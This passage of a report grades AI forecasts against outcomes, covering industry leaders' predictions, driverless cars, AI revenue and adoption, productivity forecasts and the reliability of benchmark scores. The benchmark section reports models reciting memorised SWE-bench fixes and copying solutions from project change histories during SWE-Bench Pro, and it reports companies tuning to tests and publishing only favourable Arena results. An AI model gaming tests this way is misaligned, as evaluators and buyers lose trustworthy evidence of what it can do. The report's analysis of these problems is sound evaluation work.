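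Musk's prediction was wrong if "smarter" means better at every kind of thinking. Even in mathematics, one of AI's best subjects, some teenage contestants at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad scored higher than Google DeepMind's system, which solved five of the six problems. The prediction could count as correct if "smarter" means knowing more about more subjects than any person, but leading models already did when Musk made it, so under that definition he did not forecast any change.

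Musk was more careful in October 2025, when he gave Grok 5, a planned xAI model, a 10% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) lists this in its October edition as one of the month's boldest predictions. If the model falls short, the forecast will have a Brier score of 0.01, which is close to perfect. Counting it as a failed prediction would penalize Musk for stating a probability, which company leaders rarely do.

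### Schmidt's mathematics forecast and Marcus's predictions

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt predicted that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics, and his forecast has held up well. According to Todd, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy". About fourteen months after the forecast, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem. "Pure fantasy" is not a numerical probability, but if Marcus meant a 2% chance, his Brier score would be 0.96.

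One correct forecast is weak evidence that Schmidt forecasts well, because people remember it for having come true. In April 2025 he also said that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, and it did not.

Marcus has also published dated lists of predictions. *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, posted on 1 January of that year, sorted its predictions by how confident he was. He expected no artificial general intelligence in 2025 and expected AI to replace less than 10% of the workforce. He also predicted that driverless cars would stay confined to a modest number of cities, and that agents would be far from reliable except perhaps in very narrow uses. The first three predictions were right on any ordinary reading. The fourth depends on whether programming counts as a "very narrow" use. By autumn an agent was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code, though engineers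 still checked it.

Most of these forecasts predicted no change, and such forecasts are usually right over a single year. If a breakthrough has a 10% chance of arriving each year, someone who says "not this year" every January will be right nine times out of ten without knowing anything about when it will arrive. Marcus's forecast about mathematics, which was wrong, was a harder test because something did change.

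For 2026 he again predicted no artificial general intelligence. He also expected household robots to remain mostly demonstrations, and 2025 to become known as the peak of an AI bubble. The prediction about general intelligence is harder to grade than it was a year earlier. AI now solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, yet it has had no large effect on employment, so the grade depends on whether "general intelligence" means the ability to reason or to do most jobs. For the bubble prediction, he didn't specify who has to agree that 2025 was the peak, or by when.

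### Driverless cars

Promises about driverless cars are older, so they can now be checked. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless-car project, said his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son, who would turn 16 in four and a half years, would not need a driving licence. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists this as false because in 2020 the project, by then called Waymo, ran only a limited service in parts of Phoenix. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists all the report's past forecasts, includes a more cautious one from its analysts, that no company's self-driving cars would cover more than 15 million miles in 2019. Waymo, well ahead of its rivals, covered 1.45 million.

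Musk has given a new date for when Tesla's cars will drive themselves in almost every year since 2015. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Neither prediction came true. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it. A month later Musk said that robotaxis would probably be available to half the US population by the end of the year, but they were available to only a small fraction of the population by then.

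On a lenient reading, Musk was right that cars would drive themselves, but it was Waymo that proved it. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and to anyone in San Francisco in June 2024. In July 2025 it began letting 14- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix ride alone, which fulfilled Urmson's promise for some teenagers in that city about ten years after he made it. By early 2026 Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas.

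Waymo's service has run long enough for researchers to compare its crashes with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024) compared insurance claims and found that Waymo's cars led to two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, while human drivers would have led to about 26.

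Waymo staff did most of the work on the crash comparison and wrote the insurance study with the insurer Swiss Re. Insurance claims are useful because they don't depend on what Waymo counts as a crash. Neither study can show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. American drivers cause about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash in 56.7 million miles. The results also apply only to the roads and weather in which Waymo chose to operate, mostly city streets in warm places, whereas Musk's claim was about cars that could drive anywhere. Within those limits, the studies are good evidence of better-than-human driving because they specify both the drivers and the roads being compared.

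### The State of AI Report's grades

Among analysts, the State of AI Report has the longest public record covered here. Of its 69 graded predictions since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Accuracy varied considerably by subject in a July 2026 analysis of the 59 predictions graded by then, which gave half credit for partial hits. Predictions about products, adoption and company behaviour scored 75%, those about research scored 63%, and those about investment and geopolitics each scored 38%. The last two groups had only four predictions each, so one different result would change a group's score by up to 25 points.

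Most of the report's missed predictions had the right direction but were too early. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. It also sometimes picked the right trend but the wrong company, as when it predicted that Apple's research would speed up the use of AI on personal devices.

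The analysts grade their own predictions and publish a reason for each grade, so an outsider can find where they were generous. In 2021 they predicted that a certain kind of image-recognition model would match the best existing score of 90.88% with a tenth as many parameters. They marked this correct on the basis of a model that scored 89.53% with about a fifth as many. They also predicted that someone who couldn't code would create a viral app, giving the App Store's top 100 as an example, and marked this correct because a tool drew 100,000 visitors overnight. They marked another prediction correct, that an AI song would reach the top ten in the United States or Spotify's list of the year's top hits, partly because a song reached number 27 in Germany.

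Under the report's rules, nobody edits a prediction after publication. But according to its own notes, the 2024 edition broadened a 2023 prediction that a large AI company would acquire a maker of AI chips, changing "acquires" to "acquires or builds". The prediction then counted as a hit. Changing these four generously graded hits to partials would only lower the rate of full hits from 48% to 42%, and the rate with half credit from 57% to 54%.

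Even honest grades would not measure the forecasters' skill. The forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, and there is no baseline to compare their hit rate with. Some predicted little change, such as limited progress on global AI governance, while others predicted unlikely events that a cautious forecaster would not have expected to happen. A 48% hit rate is poor for the first kind of prediction and excellent for the second.

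### How the choice of claims decides the score

Trackers of famous predictions give much lower scores. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its eleven predictions by September 2026 and counted one as true, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were Amodei's on code, Altman's on agents, Musk's on intelligence and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) found no clear successes among five predictions. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so it would omit any that came true.

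Todd reached nearly the opposite verdict in October 2026. He found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, and that things they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. The verdicts differ partly because the scoring differs. The Ledger counts Amodei's prediction as a miss, while by Todd's rule it was right about the direction, with a timeline up to three times too short.

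The choice of predictions matters just as much. The table compares how long several predictions allowed with how long the event took.

| Prediction | Time allowed | Time taken | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI writes 90% of its code (Amodei, 2025) | 6 months | 14 to 18 months | 2.3 to 3 |
| A teenager can do without a driving licence (Urmson, 2015) | 4.5 years | About 10 years, in Phoenix | About 2.3 |
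| A computer is world chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1958) | 10 years | 39 years | 3.9 |
| Teslas are completely autonomous (Musk, 2015) | 2 years | More than 10 years | More than 5 |

Predictions about software made since 2024 tend to support Todd's factor of three, but it looks too generous when older predictions or predictions about cars are included. Success rates also depend on which predictions are counted. The rate is 20% for the Ledger's five settled predictions, but 46% if they are pooled with the State of AI Report's 69. The Ledger covers what it calls the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme and therefore less likely to come true.

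The upper limit of Todd's range may partly reflect the length of his review, which covered about 18 months of progress. If a leader said at the start that something would happen in six months, the longest wait Todd could observe was three times the predicted time, and anything slower would still be unresolved. The range is a reasonable rule for predictions about what AI can do on a computer, but there is little reason to extend it to robots, jobs or superintelligence.

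Trackers also choose what to measure. Hinton said that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. The Ledger graded this by whether the number of radiologists fell, not by whether software read scans more accurately than they did.

### Who gains from a prediction

Company leaders benefit when investors and recruits expect fast progress. Another Fortune (2025) article noted that predictions of human-level AI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, and that many researchers regard them as marketing. Redwood complained that Amodei had an incentive to suggest that his prediction had come true, and that he did not clearly correct himself when journalists repeated that it had. This troubled Redwood more than the prediction itself, because Anthropic also asks the public to trust its warnings about dangerous AI.

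Leaders can also protect their reputations by allowing themselves wide margins. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of one or two years is small for a ten-year forecast, but it is two to four times the length of a six-month forecast.

Critics have incentives too. Newsletters and websites about hype attract readers by finding failed predictions, and they have less to write about when predictions succeed. Marcus's reputation depends on the industry falling short. Todd had a reason to conclude that company hype was justified, because readers had accused his March 2025 article of repeating it. In his favour, he also reported how badly his own mathematics forecast had failed.

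Because of these incentives, statements deserve more weight when the speaker faces consequences if they are false. Anthropic's figure of more than 90% for September 2026 comes from a securities filing, where a misleading statement can lead to lawsuits, so it deserves more trust than a remark on stage. Stating a probability also has consequences for the speaker, because the forecast can be scored. In the same talk as his prediction about code, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that in two to four years AI would be able to do anything a remote worker can do on a computer. If that has not happened by March 2029, his Brier score will be between 0.49 and 0.64.

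## Forecasts of revenue, adoption and productivity against economic data

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone forecast, including people who expected rapid progress in AI. AI has so far had small effects on productivity, employment and other companies' profits, as most economists predicted.

### Why the 2025 revenue forecast was too low

The AI Digest survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the questionnaire, which gave the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. Many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating growth of 2x to 3x a year, but even tripling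 the newer figure gives only $19.2 billion. Epoch AI therefore attributes the error more to revenue's rapid growth, about 4.8x in 2025, than to the outdated figure.

The outdated starting figure may have contributed about as much to the error as the underestimate of growth. The median forecast was 3.4 times the $4.7 billion that respondents saw. Applying the same growth to the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion gives about $21.8 billion. On this calculation, the starting figure was too low by a factor of 1.36 and the growth multiple by a factor of 1.4.

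Respondents could also have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, which is lower when a company is growing. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations and found nine that clearly used annualised revenue, two that clearly used the yearly total and 22 that were too vague to classify. So this confusion was probably not the main problem.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the companies' combined revenue roughly tripled in 2024. Simply forecasting that it would triple again would have beaten the median respondent, but only if the forecast started from the newer figure. Starting from $4.7 billion, it would have given about $14 billion.

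Even the companies' own revenue projections were sometimes too low. Palazzolo and Efrati wrote in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously*, in mid-2025, that the projections had sounded crazy six months earlier. Anthropic's "base case" was about $2 billion in revenue for all of 2025, but the company earned roughly $2.5 billion in the first nine months.

### Revenue forecasts for 2026

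Most forecasts for 2026 have been too low as well.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, annualised, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $105 billion by August |
| Cotra | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised, December 2026 | $110 billion | At least $105 billion by August |
| Todd | Leading AI companies, annualised, end of 2026 | $225 billion | At least $105 billion by August |
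| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company, annualised, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| SiliconANGLE | Anthropic's total revenue in 2026 | $15 billion to $20 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months |

According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in July, so the superforecasters' figure was already too low five months before the forecast date. *AI 2027* was nearly right about the end of 2025. It predicted $18 billion for the leading company, and Lifland and Kokotajlo found that OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The scenario predicted $55 billion for 2026, which Anthropic passed by the end of July. Revenue is one of the few measures on which progress has been faster than the scenario predicted.

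Industry analysts made the largest relative error in the table. SiliconANGLE (2026) published its projection for the year in February and expected OpenAI to earn about twice as much as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months alone was 1.7 times the top of the projected range, based on figures in ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

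Dario Amodei did much better on the same question. In December 2025 he told a Fortune journalist that perhaps the most likely outcome was that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year, according to a later Fortune article (2026). Epoch AI projected a crossover in mid-2026 by extrapolating each company's growth since it reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, which was 10x a year for Anthropic and 3.4x for OpenAI. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion as late as August, so Anthropic had probably moved ahead by May.

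The two companies' figures are not fully comparable because, when a customer buys access to a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. But Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion by the end of July, and its lead would disappear only if cloud providers' shares made up more than a third of that. Axios (2026) reported a combined total of about $120 billion for late July, 14% above the figure You and Bye use.

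### The slowdown in Anthropic's filing

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the filing for its stock-market listing. Revenue was $17 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It had grown 144% the quarter before. Without price cuts and discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million, growth would still have been only about 52%.

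Growth of 47% a quarter still compounds to more than 4x a year, but growth seems to have been slower than that by the end of the quarter. If July's revenue matched the $65 billion annual rate reported for the end of that month, August and September must have averaged an annual rate of about $69.5 billion, only 7% higher. This calculation is rough, because companies can work out an annual rate from a few good weeks, but it makes Todd's forecast of $225 billion look too high. To reach it, the two companies' revenue would have had to double again in about five months, and the last doubling took about four, when growth was faster.

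One slow quarter is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. In its analysis of the crossover, Epoch AI found some evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed after July 2025, to 7x a year, and its statistical test favoured a slowdown over steady growth by 7 to 1. Anthropic then more than tripled its revenue in the first three months of 2026. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough around the end of 2025 to set off a burst of sales, as ChatGPT had done three years earlier. Whether growth picks up again may depend on whether AI becomes similarly useful for other office work.

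The filing also lists operating expenses of $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic blames the loss mainly on computing capacity it bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

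Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion of it due within twelve months. The total is about 13 times its current annual revenue. Commitments on that scale amount to a forecast that revenue will keep growing for years, and an error would be costly for the company.

### What revenue is evidence of

Revenue is better evidence that a product is useful than a company's announcement that customers love it, because revenue requires customers to pay. But revenue reflects what customers expect to gain, which may be more than they actually gain.

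Some revenue comes from customers who are only experimenting. A bank might pay for 10,000 licences because its directors fear falling behind, then find a year later that few employees use them, but its payments still count as revenue for that year. Such experiments could account for part of any single year's increase. They are unlikely to explain several years of growth on their own, because customers who gained nothing in 2024 would have had time to cancel.

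Other sales depend on prices below cost. If a service costs $3 to provide and sells for $1, the sale shows only that the customer values it at $1 or more. Anthropic's accounts suggest that this isn't a large problem now. Its operating expenses exceeded revenue by only about 3%, and they included $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Investors may still be subsidising the customers, because many are start-ups that spend investors' money on AI.

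AI companies also buy from one another, so adding up their revenues counts some spending twice. If a programmer pays $100 for a coding tool and the tool's maker pays Anthropic $70 for the model behind it, the two companies report $170 in revenue, but the programmer has spent only $100. With this double counting removed, the whole generative AI industry's annualized revenue was about $175 billion in June 2026, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye.

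### Klarna's customer-service claim

The Swedish payments company Klarna shows how much the benefits claimed in a press release can differ from measured ones. In February 2024, in *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month*, the company announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing as much work as 700 full-time agents, and forecast a $40 million improvement in profit for the year.

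In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, although many commentators took the admission and the hiring as proof that the original claim was false. That November, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

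Both accounts can be true, since an assistant can answer most simple questions cheaply while giving worse service on difficult ones. The number of agents is a poor measure of either, because Klarna has to assume how many chats a person would have handled, and some customers might have found the answer on a help page without contacting anyone. Klarna's figures are evidence that the assistant does a lot of work, but they don't establish that it works as well as people do. A convincing test would assign customers at random to the assistant or a person, then compare how many got their problem solved and how many stayed with the company.

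### How much people use AI at work

LEAP's median expert expected US workers to use generative AI in 4% of their work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. According to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the question resolves using a worker survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or a similar study. Todd reports a result of 5.7% for the end of 2025.

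The panel's forecast for 2025 looks surprisingly low beside the survey's earlier results. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives 4.1% for the third quarter of 2024, so the panel in effect predicted no growth. The share had reached 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will be about 8% at the end of 2027, as the panel expected, and 12% at the end of 2030. If it keeps rising by the same percentage each year, it will be about 9% and then 19%. Todd considers his own forecast of 12% by 2027 still possible, but both trends put the share lower than that at the end of 2027.

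Other surveys give very different pictures of adoption because they ask different people about different things.

| Source | Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms that use AI | End of 2025 | About 18% |
| Census Bureau | US firms that use AI | Late 2026 | About 25% |
| St. Louis Fed | Workers who use generative AI for their job | May 2026 | 45% |
| Gallup | Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
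| Gallup | Employees who use AI at work daily | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% |

The first Census figure comes from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) and the second from Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The Gallup figures are from *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). A forecast that "half of the economy will use AI by 2026" would be right by one Gallup measure but wrong by the Census measure. Most firms are small, and a count of firms gives a bakery the same weight as a bank with 200,000 staff. The Census Bureau also changed its method in late 2025, so earlier figures are hard to compare with later ones.

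Researchers have also tried to predict which jobs will use AI most by scoring each occupation's "exposure", meaning how much of its work AI should be able to help with. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) compared such scores with the answers of nearly 14,000 workers. Some exposure scores explained about half of the variation in use between occupations. Among the exceptions, 16.8% of medical secretaries used AI against a predicted 61%, probably because they handle sensitive records. In contrast, 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used it, about twice the predicted share.

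The same study describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but the share of tasks for which most of the people who perform them use AI is below 3%. This helps explain why AI assists with only about 6% of working hours even though nearly half of workers use it.

### Profit, productivity and jobs

In a survey reported by the FRED Blog, workers' estimates of the time AI saves them rose from 1.6% of all work hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in mid-2026. Economists who run the survey had earlier estimated from the 1.6% figure that labour productivity had increased by 1.3% since ChatGPT's release, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. The same conversion applied to the 2.2% figure gives an increase of about 1.8%.

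These numbers are too small to stand out in national statistics. The increase from 1.6% to 2.2% would have added less than 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which often changes by a full point or more from one year to the next for other reasons. The numbers also depend on self-reports, which tend to be too high. Even a real time saving may not raise output, because someone who finishes a report an hour early may take a break instead of starting another task. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* warns that the gains may not immediately appear in productivity statistics.

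Companies' reports of their own profits are consistent with AI having a small effect. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before, although AI use had grown. The measure is crude because it counts a 0.1% gain and a 10% gain equally. But if AI were already producing large gains across the economy, the share should have risen.

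Evidence on jobs is similar. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a press article reporting that most economists still saw little disruption of the job market but had begun to take the possibility seriously. According to TechInformed, a March 2026 Atlanta Fed working paper found productivity gains that varied by industry and only limited job losses overall.

Building data centres adds to economic output whether or not anyone benefits from what they run, so faster growth in a year of heavy construction would not show that AI had made workers more productive. TechInformed puts the 2025 capital spending of five large technology companies at $412 billion, or about 1.3% of US output.

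### Economists' forecasts

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of more than 20. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.66% increase in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it.

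Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI could substantially affect 40% of current output, and reaches a somewhat higher estimate. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with a typical official medium-term forecast of 2.0%.

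| Forecast | Predicted effect | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity 0.66% higher after ten years | About 0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Output 1.5% higher by 2035 | About 0.15 points, with a peak of 0.2 |
| Karger and colleagues, all groups | Growth of 2.5% | 0.5 points above official forecasts |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, if AI progress is rapid | Growth of 3.5% | 1.5 points above official forecasts |

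Acemoglu's estimate may already be too low. If the survey economists are right that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.3% by early 2025, it rose more in about two years than he expected in ten. But the two measures differ, because labour productivity also rises when companies invest more, and the self-reported time savings behind the survey figure may have produced little extra output. His figure for the share of tasks is more clearly out of date, because it relies on a study of how many image-recognition tasks companies could automate profitably, which is weak evidence about agents that write software.

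The economists in the 2026 survey expected AI to improve. They assigned an average probability of 47% to a "moderate" scenario for 2030, in which AI can complete coding tasks that take a person five days, and 14% to a "rapid" one. By November 2026 the best models could already complete coding tasks of about that length roughly half the time, though the moderate scenario also includes household robots and largely automated laboratories.

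The experts' reasons for expecting little economic change had more to do with conditions outside AI than with AI itself. Some pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity because companies first had to reorganise their work. Others cited shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Disagreements about growth were mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, not how soon it would arrive.

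The result in 2030 may not settle that disagreement. All the groups had the same median growth forecast, so the result can't show which of them understood AI best. A recession or an oil shock could easily move growth by more than the half point that separates their forecast from the official one. Their forecasts for a rapid scenario are more distinctive. In that scenario, economists expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030, a drop that would be easy to detect.

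### Consultancies' forecasts

Consultancies publish many forecasts for specific dates, but these can be impossible to compare because their definitions differ. Software Strategies Blog (2026) collected estimates of the market for AI agents. Those that counted only stand-alone products ranged from $7 billion to $8.5 billion, while Gartner, which also counted agents inside other business software, forecast $201.9 billion for 2026.

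In May 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that worldwide AI spending would rise 47% that year to $2.59 trillion. The previous September, it had forecast just over $2 trillion for 2026 and about $1.5 trillion for 2025. The newer forecast implies that 2025 spending was about $1.76 trillion, so Gartner's September forecast for 2025 was too low even though the year was almost over, unless Gartner has since changed what it counts. Outsiders can't tell whether it has, because Gartner supplies both the forecast and the result. Gartner's total is about fifteen times the generative AI industry's revenue. Most of it is spending by technology suppliers and the largest cloud companies, so it measures investment in AI more than demand for it.

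Forrester predicted that three out of four companies that tried to build ambitious systems of AI agents on their own in 2025 would fail. Its review, *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?*, lists this as a hit, citing an MIT report in which 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI and Forrester's own estimate that agents were doing about as badly. Neither source counted companies that built agents on their own, so the prediction remains untested. Forrester was stricter with a prediction it could measure directly. It had predicted that more chief data officers would report to heads of IT, and it recorded a miss when its own survey showed a decline.

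The World Economic Forum bases its forecasts on surveys of employers. In *The Future of Jobs Report 2020*, employers estimated that machines did 33% of work tasks and expected 47% by 2025. The 2023 edition put the share at 34%. The 2025 edition used new categories and found that technology did 22% of tasks mainly by itself and another 30% jointly with people. Counting half of the joint tasks as machine work gives 37%, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than the employers' forecast.

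## Benchmark scores and machine-checked results

Forecasters came close on several benchmark scores for 2025, but a correct forecast is of limited use if the score can rise for reasons other than ability. Vendors' claims have the same weakness. A company that advertises 98% on a programming test implies that its product can program, but buyers can't tell whether it can from the score alone.

### Answers in the training data

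Contamination is most likely when a benchmark comes from public material. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are real bugs that people reported and fixed in public software projects. The tester gives the model the old code and a description of the bug, then runs hidden automatic tests on the model's attempted fix. The original fixes have been online for years, so they are probably in the data companies collect for training. A model that has memorized a fix can reproduce it without working out what was wrong.

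OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that staff had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a specific parameter name that the task description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. OpenAI also had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three recited fixes or task descriptions from memory in some cases.

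Those 31 tasks account for about 6 percentage points. Memory may have helped on ordinary tasks too, but it's hard to tell how often, because the model might have solved them anyway.

Answers can also leak during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

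### Tuning to the test and trying again

A company can also raise a score by training its model on tasks that resemble the test, without using the test questions. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. The gain will mostly disappear on other code if the training teaches the habits of the benchmark's twelve projects rather than general programming.

One check for tuning to a benchmark is to compare a model's scores on questions the company has seen and questions it hasn't. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in its hardest tier, Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the hidden ones, the opposite of what tuning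 would produce. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Tuning could produce that second gap, but neither difference was statistically significant. The check also can't detect tuning to the general style of the questions, which would raise both scores equally.

Repeated attempts raise a score more predictably. If a system has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 30%, ten attempts raise that chance to 97%. The effect is smaller in practice because attempts at the same problem tend to fail in the same way. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs, and eight problems (17%) at least once.

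### The software around the model

A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on its scaffold, the software that passes it a task, stores its notes and lets it use tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down. Its best score was 99.9% with a scaffold that also used OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

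The scaffold affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Across six levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard scaffold and at least 96.7% with the other.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. This figure is the relevant one for a customer who will use the model with those features. But comparing it with a rival's score on the standard scaffold would be unfair, and a reader who saw only the two numbers could not tell that the setups differed.

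### Wrong answer keys

A faulty answer key usually lowers scores, because correct answers count as wrong. OpenAI reviewed the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct patches. These faulty tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. OpenAI's 16% is better evidence because engineers examined each of the 138 tasks, and it is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362.

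If no model can pass those 82 tasks without memorised answers or lucky guesses, the highest fair score is about 84%. The median forecast of 88% for the end of 2025 was above that limit, and the actual result of 80.9% was close to it. This probably explains most of the shortfall that had puzzled Epoch AI.

Answer keys can also be too lenient. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault that engineers cited most often was that the tests checked too little, so up to 9 points of a model's score could come from incomplete fixes.

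*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post by an independent auditor, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The highest fair score would then be between 76% and 85%, so a model that scores 80.3% would have either solved nearly every fair task or passed some unfair ones.

### Reporting only the favourable tests

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors choose the better of two models' answers, and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most.

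A version's rating depends partly on its quality and partly on which visitors happened to vote, so the highest of several ratings tends to include some good luck. In the study's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best rating by about 100 points. On this kind of scale, a 100-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. The study's experiments on the real site showed that a company could gain from submitting several versions even when they were identical.

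Testers can also leave out individual tasks, usually because some don't run reliably on every computer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI considers the effect negligible. At worst, if a model scored 75% on 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be about 72%.

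### Code that passes the tests but that nobody would merge

Even a sound test may cover only part of the job. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three SWE-bench Verified projects. They were not told who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier and approved only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%.

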